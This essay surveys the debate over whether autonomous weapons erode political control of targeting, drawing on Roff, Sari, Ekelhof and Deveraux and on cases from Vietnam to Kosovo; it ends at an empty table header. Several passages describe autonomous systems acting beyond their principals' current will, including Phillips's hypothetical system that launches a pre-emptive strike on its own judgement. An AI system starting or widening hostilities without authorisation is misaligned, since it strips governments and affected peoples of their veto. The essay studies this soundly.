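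Some war aims are vague on purpose. In 1990 the UN Security Council authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and to "restore international peace and security in the area". The second part could have meant a ceasefire at the border or a march on Baghdad, so governments that would have disagreed over the details could all vote for it. Anyone drawing up a target list from that phrase would have had to decide what it meant, which the governments had left open.

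War aims also change. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States wanted to push North Korea back over the 38th parallel. By October it wanted to unify the country. By the following spring, with a Chinese army in the war, it was willing to settle for something close to the original border. A power station in the far north was irrelevant to the first aim, worth preserving for the second, and possibly a means of pressure under the third. A target list that was right in September would have been wrong by November, even if nobody had made a mistake in drawing it up.

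Choosing targets also affects bargaining. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the power to hurt an enemy is most useful while it is held in reserve, because a government can threaten to destroy only what is still standing. An intact refinery can therefore be worth more in negotiations than a burning one. Analysts cannot count the neutral countries that stayed out of a war because a port was spared, as they can count the days an enemy army went without diesel. A system that learned from measured results would therefore tend to undervalue restraint.

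James Johnson gives an example of such a target in an article for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. In his fictional war over Taiwan in 2027, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon responds with a limited conventional strike on the Yulin naval base on Hainan island. A naval base in wartime is a lawful target, and the strike would weaken Chinese command and control. But China's nuclear missile submarines are also based there. In the story, Beijing thinks the Americans are trying to disable its nuclear deterrent, and the war gets much worse. An American government that wanted to save Taiwan without a nuclear crisis would have had good reason to spare the base.

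Johnson tells the story to warn that AI could become a "de facto strategic actor". The drones that attack the carrier fit that description. At Yulin, however, people authorise the strike, and the AI on the American side only works out the weapons and timing. The example is good evidence that a target can be strategic, but it doesn't show that machines are worse than people at recognising when one is.

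It is also an easy case for a planner, who could put nuclear bases on the restricted list. Suppose instead that Washington has opened secret talks and promised to leave all of Hainan alone while they last. Half a dozen officials know. An ordinary airfield on the island is now off limits, and neither the targeting staff nor their software could work out why from any sensor. The government can still send an unexplained order not to attack Hainan, and both the staff and the software could obey it, but only if somebody remembers to send it and it arrives in time.

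Human staffs struggle with all of this too. MacArthur had direct access to his government and still disagreed with it about the purpose of the war. But a good staff officer can recognise an awkward case and ask. An AI agent may be able to do the same, since Davidovic says these agents can stop to seek human input. It is much less certain that an agent would stop at the right moments, because the airfield on Hainan looks like any other airfield.

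### How the weapon could affect the peace

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, Roff (2015) also asked whether a state may go to war at all if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons. This argument does not depend on who chooses the targets. *Jus ad bellum* is the part of just war theory about starting wars, and its principle of proportionality requires a war to do at least as much good as harm. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Roff counted every foreseeable harm but only the benefits connected to the just cause. An economic boom caused by the war would not help to justify it, though a slump would count against it.

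She took what should be the easiest case. One state unjustly threatens another, and the victim can defend itself entirely with machines. If the war lasted one round, the defender would lose no soldiers and the decision would look simple. But the enemy will react, so the defender has to add up the benefits *b* and harms *h* of every round:

P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)]

Tᵢ stands for each successive round, and the war is proportionate only if P is at least zero. With invented numbers, a first round with 10 units of benefit and 2 of harm scores 8. If the way the defender fought makes the second round longer and more bitter, with 1 unit of benefit and 12 of harm, that round scores −11. P is then −3, so the war is not proportionate.

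Roff expected the later rounds to go badly because autonomous weapons would start an arms race and make a negotiated peace less likely. She argued that sending machines shows the enemy that their lives are not worth risking a soldier for, and she cited evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had bred hatred and helped terrorist groups to recruit. Such hatred makes wars harder to settle. According to figures she quoted, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in negotiation, whereas two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. She thought autonomous weapons would make wars between states more like civil wars. She concluded that even a clearly just war of defence would be impermissible if a state fought it with these weapons.

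That is a lot to conclude from evidence about remotely piloted aircraft hunting members of armed groups, and Roff called her own arguments "conjectural". Phillips replies that any inequality between armies causes resentment, including greater numbers or a better position on the field, and that a state with a just cause need not worry so much about what its opponent thinks. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, argue that nobody knows how the severity of one war affects the next, so a calculation that includes future wars is too indeterminate to support a conclusion about any weapon. They add that this does not make the weapons acceptable.

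These objections defeat the prohibition, but they are weaker against the idea behind it, that a government should consider how its weapons will affect the peace it wants. Clausewitz would have agreed with that idea. But this is a different problem from the one in Roff's 2014 paper, because if she is right about resentment, it would arise even if a minister had personally approved every target.

### Whether machines would make war easier to start

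Roff also expected war to become more common as it became easier to wage. Heller calls a version of this argument the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. In this version, voters dislike seeing their soldiers killed, so a democratic government that can send machines instead has less reason to avoid war. He thinks this is "almost certainly descriptively correct". He also thinks its supporters understate it, because voters dislike killing foreign civilians too, and more precise weapons would weaken that restraint.

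Heller nevertheless rejects the argument as a reason for a ban. Such a ban would keep soldiers in danger so that their deaths could deter politicians, and it would apply to countries defending themselves, such as Ukraine, as well as to aggressors. The same argument would also count against high-altitude bombing, drones, rocket artillery and even sniper rifles, all of which protect the people who use them. To be consistent, its supporters would have to give up most of the weapons of the past century.

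This reply addresses how often wars occur but not Roff's point about negotiated peace. The debate has also moved far from the question of political control. A government that starts a war because machines have made war easier to wage is in full control of that decision, and the objection is that it has too much freedom to make it.

### Who went to war?

Phillips considers a case in which the government does not make that decision. A state deploys an autonomous system in peacetime to watch for threats from armed groups abroad. The system pieces together evidence of an imminent attack, determines that diplomacy cannot prevent it, and strikes first. Phillips stipulates that the threat was real, the system kept civilian deaths to a minimum, and the state lost nobody. Phillips then asks, "Who went to war here?"

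Just war theory requires a proper authority, normally a state, to decide to fight. If an autonomous system chooses the first target, the government may learn of the war only after it has started. The worry about target lists therefore also applies to the choice of the first target, which is the most political targeting decision.

Phillips gives two reasons to doubt that a state can keep political control of an autonomous system by authorising it in advance, as it authorises a general to return fire. First, the keenest supporters of such systems do not want them to carry out a government's political will. MacIntosh (2014), for instance, defends automating war and even lawmaking and law enforcement, partly on the grounds that designers can build machines without human biases. On that view, a machine would fight for justice, whatever its government wanted. Second, authority includes a veto.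 The people in whose name a state fights must be able to refuse the war, and so, on the account Phillips follows, must the people it is meant to help, as the Kuwaitis could have done in 1991. An autonomous system could finish a war before either group heard about it, which would leave them no chance to refuse.

Phillips does not conclude that such systems must be banned. If they started only wars that were just, perhaps the requirement of proper authority should be dropped. Phillips also finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War.

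The argument about the veto is strong, but Phillips partly assumes that the veto would be lost. In the story, officials cannot change the system's course "because, after all, it is autonomous", but an autonomous weapon can still have an operator able to override it. Speed is a better reason to expect the veto to fail, since an override is of little use to a government that has four seconds to consider it. A state could avoid this by requiring the system to wait for permission before the first shot of a war, even if not for later shots, but it would then risk the enemy firing first while the cabinet decides.

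## The case that commanders and governments would keep control

One can accept that choosing targets takes political judgement but deny that an autonomous weapon would take over that judgement. On this view, governments and headquarters decide which kinds of target are worth attacking and leave the weapon only the last step of finding one, so a government gives up very little control.

### Selection as a series of filters

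The most careful basis for this view is *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Sari (2026). It describes target selection as a series of filters, each of which removes some of the remaining candidates. In NATO's process, the first filter is political: the Council approves target sets. Validation and the commander's ranking come next. The last filter is positive identification, when a crew or a sensor confirms just before the attack that the target is valid.

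For now, an autonomous weapon applies only the innermost filter. It has to carry its own sensors and computers, whereas validating a target takes intelligence from a whole headquarters and judgement about which sources to trust. Sari finds that militaries have automated separate tasks at every stage but have not joined them into one automatic process, even at headquarters. The best-known candidate for a weapon that carries out the whole process is the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition. A UN panel reported that it was used in Libya in 2020 and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the munition developed and validated its own targets.

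The argument is appealing because people would rule out far more objects than the weapon would, but that count is a poor measure of control. Suppose a campaign staff starts with 10,000 objects. The approved target sets leave 3,000, validation leaves 400, and the commander's ranking leaves 60 for this week. A planner then gives a weapon a search area with six radars in it, and the weapon picks one. People have ruled out 9,994 objects and the weapon five, but the weapon's choice could still matter a great deal because one of the six radars may have a neighbouring country's technicians inside.

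### Evidence from people who do targeting

The filters come from doctrine, which headquarters may not follow closely. Ekelhof studied how targeting works in practice. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research, which gave her access to documents that civilians rarely see. She also took part in targeting courses and war games, watched exercises, and talked to more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, lawyers, weapons specialists and commanders.

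She found that people exercise control throughout the process, much of it before anyone uses a weapon. One Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. She thought autonomy could reduce human control but would not inevitably do so, and could even increase it by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield. Every decision in a long chain narrows the choices of the people further down, so a military that adds software to one part may weaken control in another without noticing. She thought software that shapes what analysts see could matter more than a weapon.

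This is good evidence about where control lies now but weaker evidence about the future, since Ekelhof showed only that both outcomes are possible and called her conclusions tentative. She also describes the political guidance that NATO governments give as "often very broad and vague", which counts against the filter argument because the outermost filter may let a great deal through.

### What people decide and what the weapon decides

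To see which tasks people hand over to a weapon, Sari looks at the legal duty to verify a target before attacking it. He divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. He then works out whether a person or the weapon would do each task, using two Israeli weapons as examples.

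With the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, people do the legal work before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals, and set how closely a signal must match. The weapon detects emissions, compares them with the library and dives at the source of a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. It does little of the targeting work, because the signal it uses to recognise a target is also what puts the target in the approved class.

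The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and machine learning. Normally the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns each bomb a particular target of that type. Rafael, the manufacturer, lets the customer's rules determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else. Sari imagines using such a weapon more ambitiously, to search an area for both mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, rank what it finds and divide its attacks among them.

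People would still choose the classes of target and the criteria for ranking them. But the weapon would recognise targets by learned visual features, which are only proxies for what makes something a lawful target. If the weapon also adjusted those features itself, it would begin to change the approved class, as Moyes's self-constructed profile would. Deciding whether to attack a missile launcher or a howitzer first is also a smaller-scale version of the ranking that a NATO commander does.

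The legal analysis implies that human control is not complete at launch. People cannot finish verifying a target before they launch a weapon that will find its own, because no particular object has been selected yet. They also cannot weigh the harm to civilians around it. The ICRC wants people to make these judgements in advance for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari thinks that is impossible, and concludes that a machine may lawfully do some of the verifying, and occasionally all four tasks, if it does them well enough. So the most careful form of the filter argument shows that people keep most, but not all, of the control over a target.

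### The missile and the convoy

In a November 2014 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Roff described a disagreement between two of her colleagues over whether Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile is autonomous. One said it is, because it selects and attacks a target, while the other said it isn't, because people choose the targets before launch.

Roff thought both were right. People choose an enemy convoy, or the patch of sea it occupies. The missile then navigates there on its own, even through areas where other weapons cannot, and picks a ship from the convoy by a method that had not been made public. She asked whether the control that matters is over choosing the ship or over choosing the patch of sea.

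For most convoys, the control that matters is over which patch of sea to attack. Whoever ordered the attack has already accepted the loss of any ship in the convoy, and the war will go much the same whichever ship the missile hits. Sometimes the choice of ship does matter. In September 1944 an American submarine attacked a Japanese convoy and sank the *Rakuyo Maru*, which was carrying more than 1,300 British and Australian prisoners of war, most of whom died. But a human captain had chosen that ship, without knowing the prisoners were aboard.

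### Widening the search

The missile's choice becomes more important as people loosen the limits on it. Time and area are connected, because a moving target can be further away the older the information about it is. If a convoy can sail in any direction at speed *v*, then after time *t* it could be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

A convoy travelling at 20 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of where it was seen half an hour ago, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. The area quadruples each time the delay doubles, so it reaches about 45,000 square nautical miles after six hours and 2.9 million, roughly the size of Canada, after two days.

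In the 1980s, the US Navy built the Tomahawk anti-ship missile to hit ships beyond the horizon, but never used it against an enemy. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes how crews would have fired the missile towards a ship, and the missile would then have searched the area the ship might have reached by then.

If an autonomous weapon is confined to a small area of sea, the convoy it is meant to attack may be the only thing afloat there. A larger area will also contain fishing boats, neutral tankers and perhaps another country's navy, so the target profile has to exclude ships that the smaller boundary would have kept out. A tight boundary can therefore make up for a less specific target profile. The US government made a similar point in 2018, when it argued at the UN that confining an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex would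 be much like firing artillery at the complex.

How long a weapon stays active matters even when it does not move. The American CAPTOR mine sat on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. It ignored surface ships, and the Cold War plan was to use it against Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But even with a narrow target profile and a well-chosen location, anyone who laid such a mine was also making a decision about submarines that had not yet left port, and the crisis might be over by the time they arrived.

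A reasonable test of whether a weapon's choice is political is whether the government would accept every strike the weapon's limits allow, since there is no fixed size at which a choice becomes political. If the government would accept them all, the choice makes no political difference, but if it would object to some, the choice has political consequences and the weapon probably makes it without any relevant political information.

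| Limit | Usually leaves a tactical choice | Usually leaves a political choice |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The sea around a convoy that a patrol has just located | An ocean that neutral navies also use |
| Duration | A half-hour flight | A patrol that could outlast ceasefire talks |
| Target profile | One class of enemy destroyer | Any ship that helps the enemy's war effort |

The choice of target can be political even when the weapon is tightly limited. A Harpy sent against the radar with foreign technicians could have had a small search area, a short flight and a narrow target profile, and the choice to attack it would still have been political.

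### Roff's ladder

The post was about "meaningful human control". Article 36 had brought the phrase to UN talks that May, but nobody had defined it. Roff proposed thinking of control as a ladder instead of asking whether a person pulls the trigger. An analyst would start with the commander and work through the targeting process to the specialists who match weapons to targets. The analyst would note who makes each decision, what information they use, and when a particular weapon enters the discussion. This would help show whether the weapon is appropriate for a given use, and might reveal that some weapons are never appropriate.

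Targeting with the anti-ship missile might involve four levels of decision. A commander decides to cut the enemy's supplies by sea, a staff picks a convoy, a planner sets the search area and the profile, and the missile selects a ship. If the planner makes the search area big enough to hold several convoys, the same missile, without any modification, also takes over the staff's choice of convoy.

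Roff worried that the ladder might be too laborious, or so formulaic that companies would build weapons right up to whatever line it drew. Her alternative was to define what makes control "meaningless," which would include launching a weapon without considering its targets, the likely consequences or the presence of civilians, and launching one that patrols perpetually. States would also have to decide whether a weapon may attack targets of opportunity or only those that people identified beforehand, and how large an area it may search. She doubted that control would mean much if that area were something like the entire Pacific.

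The ladder brings Roff close to Ekelhof. Both look for control in the whole targeting process, and both would judge a weapon by the decisions people have made before using it. Neither thinks that a weapon's autonomy alone determines whether people keep control. They differ mainly in emphasis. Roff warns in her 2014 paper about a machine that takes over the upper rungs, while Ekelhof stresses that people can choose to keep them.

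A reader of Duck of Minerva suggested that if the missile could be relied on to hit a particular kind of ship, people would still be doing the targeting, "just at a greater degree of abstraction". That is true, but "enemy shipping" is also a kind of target, and a government that approves attacks on it has decided much less than one that approves an attack on a convoy.

### The military case for delegating within limits

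Armed forces have practical reasons to let weapons find their own targets. The enemy may jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Valuable targets, such as command posts and long-range rocket launchers, may be spread widely deep in enemy territory, where a headquarters has too few aircraft and analysts to look for them all. Incoming missiles may arrive faster than a crew can react.

Deveraux argues that people remain in control in all these cases, because they design the weapons, give them their missions, and decide when and where to use them. He thinks Pentagon policy has plenty on developing autonomous weapons but too little on using them. He would add four requirements. Trained and certified staff should plan each mission, and orders should specify who may launch. Commanders should restrict each mission to suit the circumstances, using a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement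 areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. When something goes wrong, the unit should investigate and share what it learns.

He also warns that letting only the head of the Pentagon or a regional commander approve a launch "would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" that units would seldom use. He would let a joint task force or a division release weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion release less controversial ones. The United States already handles some missiles and scatterable mines this way.

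Defensive weapons provide the best evidence that such limits work. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts and officials from 20 states, describes C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. A commander decides when to switch it on, watches it and can switch it off. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out where it may fire. One speaker said there had been no reported incident of collateral damage in 11 years. Asked whether people had time to intervene, a speaker replied that the system ran only for limited periods. The commander's control therefore depended less on stopping a particular shot than on limiting what the system did and keeping its information up to date.

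Some soldiers would delegate much less than Deveraux. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where the enemy hides among civilians. He led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. His story also shows that human control doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a capable person with good information can still badly misjudge a target.

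Deveraux's claim that people are always in control is too strong. Someone who rolls a boulder down a hill chooses the boulder, the hill and the moment, but cannot control the boulder after letting go. Political control includes being able to change or stop an attack once it has begun, and careful planning before launch does not provide that.

### When the orders go out of date

Limits set in advance reflect what a government wanted when it set them. Suppose it sends drones to watch an enemy supply road for three days. On the second morning it agrees to let a neutral country's aid convoy use the road, but it cannot update the drones because the enemy is jamming the radio link. The drones then attack the convoy while working as designed and within the authorized limits on place, time and type of target.

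One of Deveraux's own hypothetical missions is very similar. Loitering munitions watch a supply route and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel carrier. They can continue if communications fail. He accepts that a strike could happen without anyone knowing, in which case a government might learn about the aid convoy from the neutral country's ambassador.

Military lawyers already know that targets go out of date. The British manual on the law of war requires staffs to keep reviewing their target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. As Sari points out, a target board validates a file about a target, perhaps weeks before the attack. A weapon with better sensors might detect that the headquarters' tents and aerials have gone, but it could not detect that the government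 has changed its mind, as with the airfield on Hainan.

Human forces have the same problem. British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. But people who are out of contact can sometimes get news from a messenger, a radio broadcast or an enemy officer with a white flag, whereas a weapon can respond only to the signals its designers anticipated.

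Governments could keep control by authorizing autonomous weapons to attack only for short periods. Pentagon policy already requires these weapons to finish within a set time and area. A weapon that cannot do so must get new instructions, destroy itself or return to base. A government that might change its policy within a day could insist on flights of an hour or two. But long patrols beyond the reach of communications are one of the main military attractions of these weapons, so the safest limits would rule out some of the most useful missions.

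### Fewer filters

The filter argument is also strongest for deliberate targeting, where there is plenty of time. Ekelhof wrote mainly about this kind of targeting, excluding self-defence and leaving the distinct problems of autonomy in dynamic targeting for later work. Yet Sari finds that an autonomous weapon, which finds an object and attacks it at once, works far more like dynamic targeting. In dynamic targeting, the separate steps of validating a target and approving an attack become one decision, often made in a single cell. The evidence that people keep control is therefore weaker for the kind of targeting that autonomous weapons most resemble.

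The limits set in advance still apply, but there is no longer a series of people who might each have noticed something odd.

Dynamic targeting could also make up a large part of a major war. Ekelhof reports that NATO countries found in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and in the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Analysing an enemy's fuel supply or air defences can take months, and doing so to a country you are at peace with is politically sensitive. A sudden invasion could leave NATO reacting to whatever appeared, which she compares to Whac-A-Mole. She also thought governments might abandon their own limits on autonomy in a major war if their enemies were taking more risks.

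### Approval without content

A broad target profile can make approval less meaningful even when there is time for it. In the earlier example, people cut 10,000 objects down to 60 before a weapon chose among six. Suppose a commander instead gives a fleet of drones the 3,000 objects in the approved target sets and lets the drones find 60 to attack. The government has approved the same target sets as before and may well have signed the same document. But the drones now do the work of the validation board and of the commander who ranks the targets.

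Vague political guidance matters more for autonomous weapons than for human staffs. A loose instruction to attack the enemy's fuel supply does little harm if several headquarters spend weeks working out what it should mean, but nobody does that if the instruction goes more or less directly into a target profile.

### What each side has to show

To show that governments would keep control, defenders of these weapons have to establish two things about a given mission. Somebody with the right authority could foresee the kinds of strike it allowed and would accept all of them, and the permission would expire, or someone could withdraw it, before policy was likely to change. Showing that people write the target profile is not enough. A ship's defensive gun in the open ocean easily meets both conditions. A Harpy on a short flight over a known battlefield probably does too, if someone has checked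 who is operating the radars. A drone that spends three days over a supply road, out of contact, does not.

Critics who say that oversight would disappear have to show not only that a machine makes the final choice, but also that armed forces would use weapons with such loose limits and that a pilot or submarine crew with the same orders and the same broken radio would have done better. The sinking of the *Rakuyo Maru* suggests that human crews would sometimes do no better.

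Past restraint is some evidence that commanders and governments would keep control. The Pentagon never fielded the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, and the Navy never fired its Tomahawk anti-ship missile at an enemy. But cost was one reason for that restraint, because commanders were reluctant to use an expensive missile on a search that might find nothing. Deveraux expects cheap, mass-produced drones to make them less reluctant, since a commander can afford to send hundreds of drones on such a search.

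## The case that machines would give political leaders more control, judged against the record since Vietnam

A weapon that stays in contact with its operators might give a government more control over targeting, whereas one that has lost contact takes decisions away from it. A minister who can watch through a drone's camera and change its instructions from the capital no longer needs the officers who used to stand between him and the target. On this third view, the centralization view, networks and machines that follow instructions reliably would shift decisions about individual attacks to political leaders, who might then interfere too much. Roff expected autonomy to loosen command, so her view and the centralization view can't both be right about the same weapon.

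### Mission command and the long screwdriver

Most Western armies teach mission command, in which a commander says what he wants to achieve and leaves subordinates to choose how. For example, a brigadier might order a company to stop the enemy crossing a river before dawn, rather than to defend a particular bridge. If the bridge has already collapsed, the company's captain can then move to the ford instead of staying to guard it.

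In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Marine Corps University Press, 2020), Simonetti and Tripodi credit much of the idea of delegating decisions to subordinates to Helmuth von Moltke, a nineteenth-century Prussian general whose battlefields were too large for one person to direct. They fear that technology has removed the practical need for such delegation. In 1940, nobody could have controlled the German 7th Panzer Division in detail as it crossed France. When the US 1st Marine Division advanced into Iraq in 2003, its whole chain of command watched from a distance, and it kept its freedom to act only because its superiors chose to allow it. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for platoon or squad operations.

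They argue that automation will give political leaders even more control. Machines will speed up gathering information, interpreting it and acting on it, while people will still make the decisions, but at a higher level. When decisions must be made in seconds, there is no time to consult each headquarters in turn. A leader with an AI adviser may come to treat it as an "all-seeing oracle" and stop consulting experienced staff. Leaders might entirely bypass the operational level of command, where NATO ranks its targets. They also worry that wars that seem free of risk will tempt leaders to strike first.

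Software's inability to dispute or resist orders strengthens the case. MacArthur could argue with Truman about the purpose of the Korean War, and the US Navy could resist Kennedy's questions about the quarantine of Cuba. A president who had secretly promised to spare Hainan could have an airfield there added to a no-strike list, and every weapon that received the update would avoid it without anyone having to be told why.

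The argument from speed is less convincing. If there is no time to consult a colonel, there is hardly time to consult a president.

In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), the British strategy scholar Kenneth Payne concluded that the speed of machines would give political leaders more control. British officers complain about the "long screwdriver", a distant superior who adjusts small details on the battlefield. Payne had always been a bit sceptical of this complaint, because senior people have too little attention to micromanage much. He suspected that subordinates often restrain themselves because somebody might be watching.

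Payne expected tactical AI to move decisions back towards the battlefield, where a machine would make them. Asking for permission takes time and requires a radio link that an enemy can attack. A machine that decides for itself avoids both problems, but its commander then has little say in how it interprets his intent. Payne thought that intent would be difficult to specify in advance, since leaders often discover how hard they are willing to fight only as events unfold. Having a person review each decision before the machine acts would be fine where losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people, but it would be a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines don't wait for human approval.

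The two arguments mostly concern different machines. Simonetti and Tripodi's prediction fits a surveillance drone with a good satellite link and an hour to spare, while Payne's fits swarms fighting each other while their communications are jammed. There is already some evidence about the first kind of machine, because radios and satellites have let leaders intervene in individual attacks for sixty years.

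### North Vietnam, 1965–68

President Lyndon Johnson is the standard example of a leader who did so. In February 1965 he ordered "measured and limited air action" against North Vietnam, a campaign called Rolling Thunder. According to Air Force Magazine (2015), officials chose the first target, a depot at Xom Bang, because it was important enough to send a message but not too important. By the middle of March the campaign consisted of one mission a week.

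Johnson and a handful of advisers approved the fixed targets, such as depots, bridges and power stations, often over lunch on Tuesdays. For most of the campaign no serving officer had a regular seat at those lunches. The Joint Chiefs proposed targets and the White House released them in small numbered packages. Rolling Thunder 53, from early 1967, contained nine targets. Bad weather prevented attacks on six of them, and crews had no renewed authority to attack those six until the next package came on 23 February. In January 1967, Walt Rostow's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* listed the president's options on one set of recommendations as lines to tick. Johnson ticked approval, and also an option to change the word "should" to "will".

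Johnson had a strategic reason for this care. China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and he did not want to fight China again. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* records Secretary of State Dean Rusk urging great caution around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong during a White House discussion shortly before bombing resumed in January 1966. Rusk wanted to make it clear that any escalation would come from the other side.

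The president's advisers disagreed about what the bombing was for. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, from the Pentagon's secret history of the war, describes Joint Chiefs who thought only dramatic force would affect North Vietnam's will, and civilian officials who mostly preferred gradual pressure with the threat of more to come. Another volume, *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, lists four purposes from early 1966: to obstruct infiltration into the South, bring about negotiations, provide something to bargain with and keep up South Vietnamese morale. Bombing a bridge on a supply route might help obstruct infiltration but, by Schelling's reasoning, the bridge might be worth more intact as something to bargain with.

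Parks (1982), a military lawyer, reports that pilots and their commanders complained bitterly about civilian restrictions on which targets they could attack and how they flew the attacks. Some complaints were surely justified. A target that a crew could not see in January might be worth less in late February, and an enemy who noticed which areas the Americans avoided could put supplies there.

The restrictions' effect on the war as a whole is harder to judge. China sent many thousands of engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam but never sent an army south to fight the Americans, as it had in Korea. Johnson's caution may well be part of the reason. Yet the war grew enormously while he was choosing the targets. Attack sorties against the North rose from about 25,000 in 1965 to more than 100,000 in 1967. American marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March 1965 to defend the air base there.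 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* quotes Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, as saying later that authorising Rolling Thunder "unexpectedly triggered" the use of American troops in ground combat. This was a kind of unintended escalation, under a president who personally approved targets but had not foreseen that the air bases would need ground troops to defend them.

Johnson also delegated most individual choices of target, despite his reputation for micromanaging them. Most Rolling Thunder sorties were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots searched approved routes and areas for trucks, boats and trains, and decided for themselves what to hit.

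### Baghdad, 1991

The leaders of the 1991 war against Iraq had watched Vietnam and wanted to avoid repeating it. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, told the Washington Institute that the president had set clear military objectives, such as liberating Kuwait, and the generals had drawn up a plan to achieve them. Arkin (1997) found in *Baghdad*, a study for the US Air Force's professional journal, that Cheney and Secretary of State James Baker still reviewed the target list in some detail before the war. Planners labelled the surroundings of each target in Baghdad as isolated, residential or industrial, and flagged nearby hospitals and mosques.

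Washington tightened its control after the bombing killed civilians. At the end of January, aircraft began attacking bridges in central Baghdad because planners suspected that the bridges carried cables used to order missile launches. On 4 February an attack on a bridge in the southern town of Nasiriyah killed civilians. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the theatre commander that Baghdad's bridges weren't worth the risk. Then, on 13 February, stealth aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district that planners had listed as a command post. Several hundred civilians were sheltering inside, and most of them died. Washington then insisted on approving every target in the city.

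Stealth aircraft attacked Baghdad again the next night, then dropped nothing on it for four days before returning on a few more nights. On the last day of the war, they dropped 21 bombs on the empty headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party, the heaviest attack of the war on a leadership target in the capital.

Arkin's evidence suggests that the political restrictions interrupted a campaign that was achieving little anyway. He inspected nearly every target in Baghdad after the war and found no concrete evidence that any leadership building had been in use when bombs hit it. Iraqi officials had moved out, sometimes to other ministries, and sent their orders by courier. He blames the planners, who had spread a few bombs over many buildings.

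Arkin's findings about the people in charge are more troubling for the centralization view. Powell asked on 13 February what the value was of "making the rubble bounce", and years later wrote of pounding Baghdad for over a month. Coalition forces delivered only 330 bombs and missiles on the city in 43 days, totaling 287 tons, equal to about a third of one percent of the 84,200 tons that American aircraft dropped in the whole war. By the end of January they had flown about 60 strikes there, under a third of the number planned. Powell had every briefing he could want and the authority to stop the bombing, but he was badly mistaken about how much there had been. A live picture from every aircraft might have corrected him, or it might equally have given him more vivid pictures of a few explosions, as television already had.

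### Kosovo, 1999

Several governments had a say in choosing targets when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to make it withdraw its forces from Kosovo. The allies approved the campaign in broad phases and could object to particular attacks under the alliance's procedures. In practice, the American, British and French governments reviewed the most sensitive targets, such as those in central Belgrade or likely to kill many civilians. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, thought the gradual approach was a mistake and wanted to hit the capital hard on the first night.

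The reviews slowed the campaign's growth but did not prevent it. NATO began with fewer than 200 approved targets and had more than 900 by the end, as governments that had expected Yugoslavia to give in within days agreed to bomb the electricity supply, bridges and state television.

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. The CIA had proposed this target, the only one it nominated in the war, after an officer estimated the building's position from street numbers on nearby roads. The databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Many Western diplomats had been inside the new building, but nobody asked them. According to later press accounts, President Clinton himself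 approved the target based on a short summary that described it as a warehouse.

Allied review did not help either, because the Americans planned B-2 missions separately from the alliance's. Review by French or British ministers might not have helped anyway, because the summary described the target as a warehouse.

This closely resembles the earlier hypothetical case of the radar with foreign technicians, except that here approval came from the highest level. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington, and NATO largely stopped bombing Belgrade for about two weeks. The war did not widen, but that was due more to an American apology and Chinese restraint than to anything in the approval process.

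### Drone strikes from 2013 to 2026

American strikes on suspected terrorists outside recognised war zones are the best test of how networks affect who makes targeting decisions. The aircraft are slow and well connected, and an analyst may watch one person for weeks, so if technology moves decisions up the chain of command, it should do so in these strikes.

For a while, the record seemed to support the case that machines would give political leaders more control. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* (2025) describes a leaked Pentagon study showing that strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed approval from seven decision-makers, including President Obama, and that one dissent stopped the operation. Four sets of rules have governed such strikes since then, two of them using the same document.

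| Rules in force | Who could approve a named person as a target |
|---|---|
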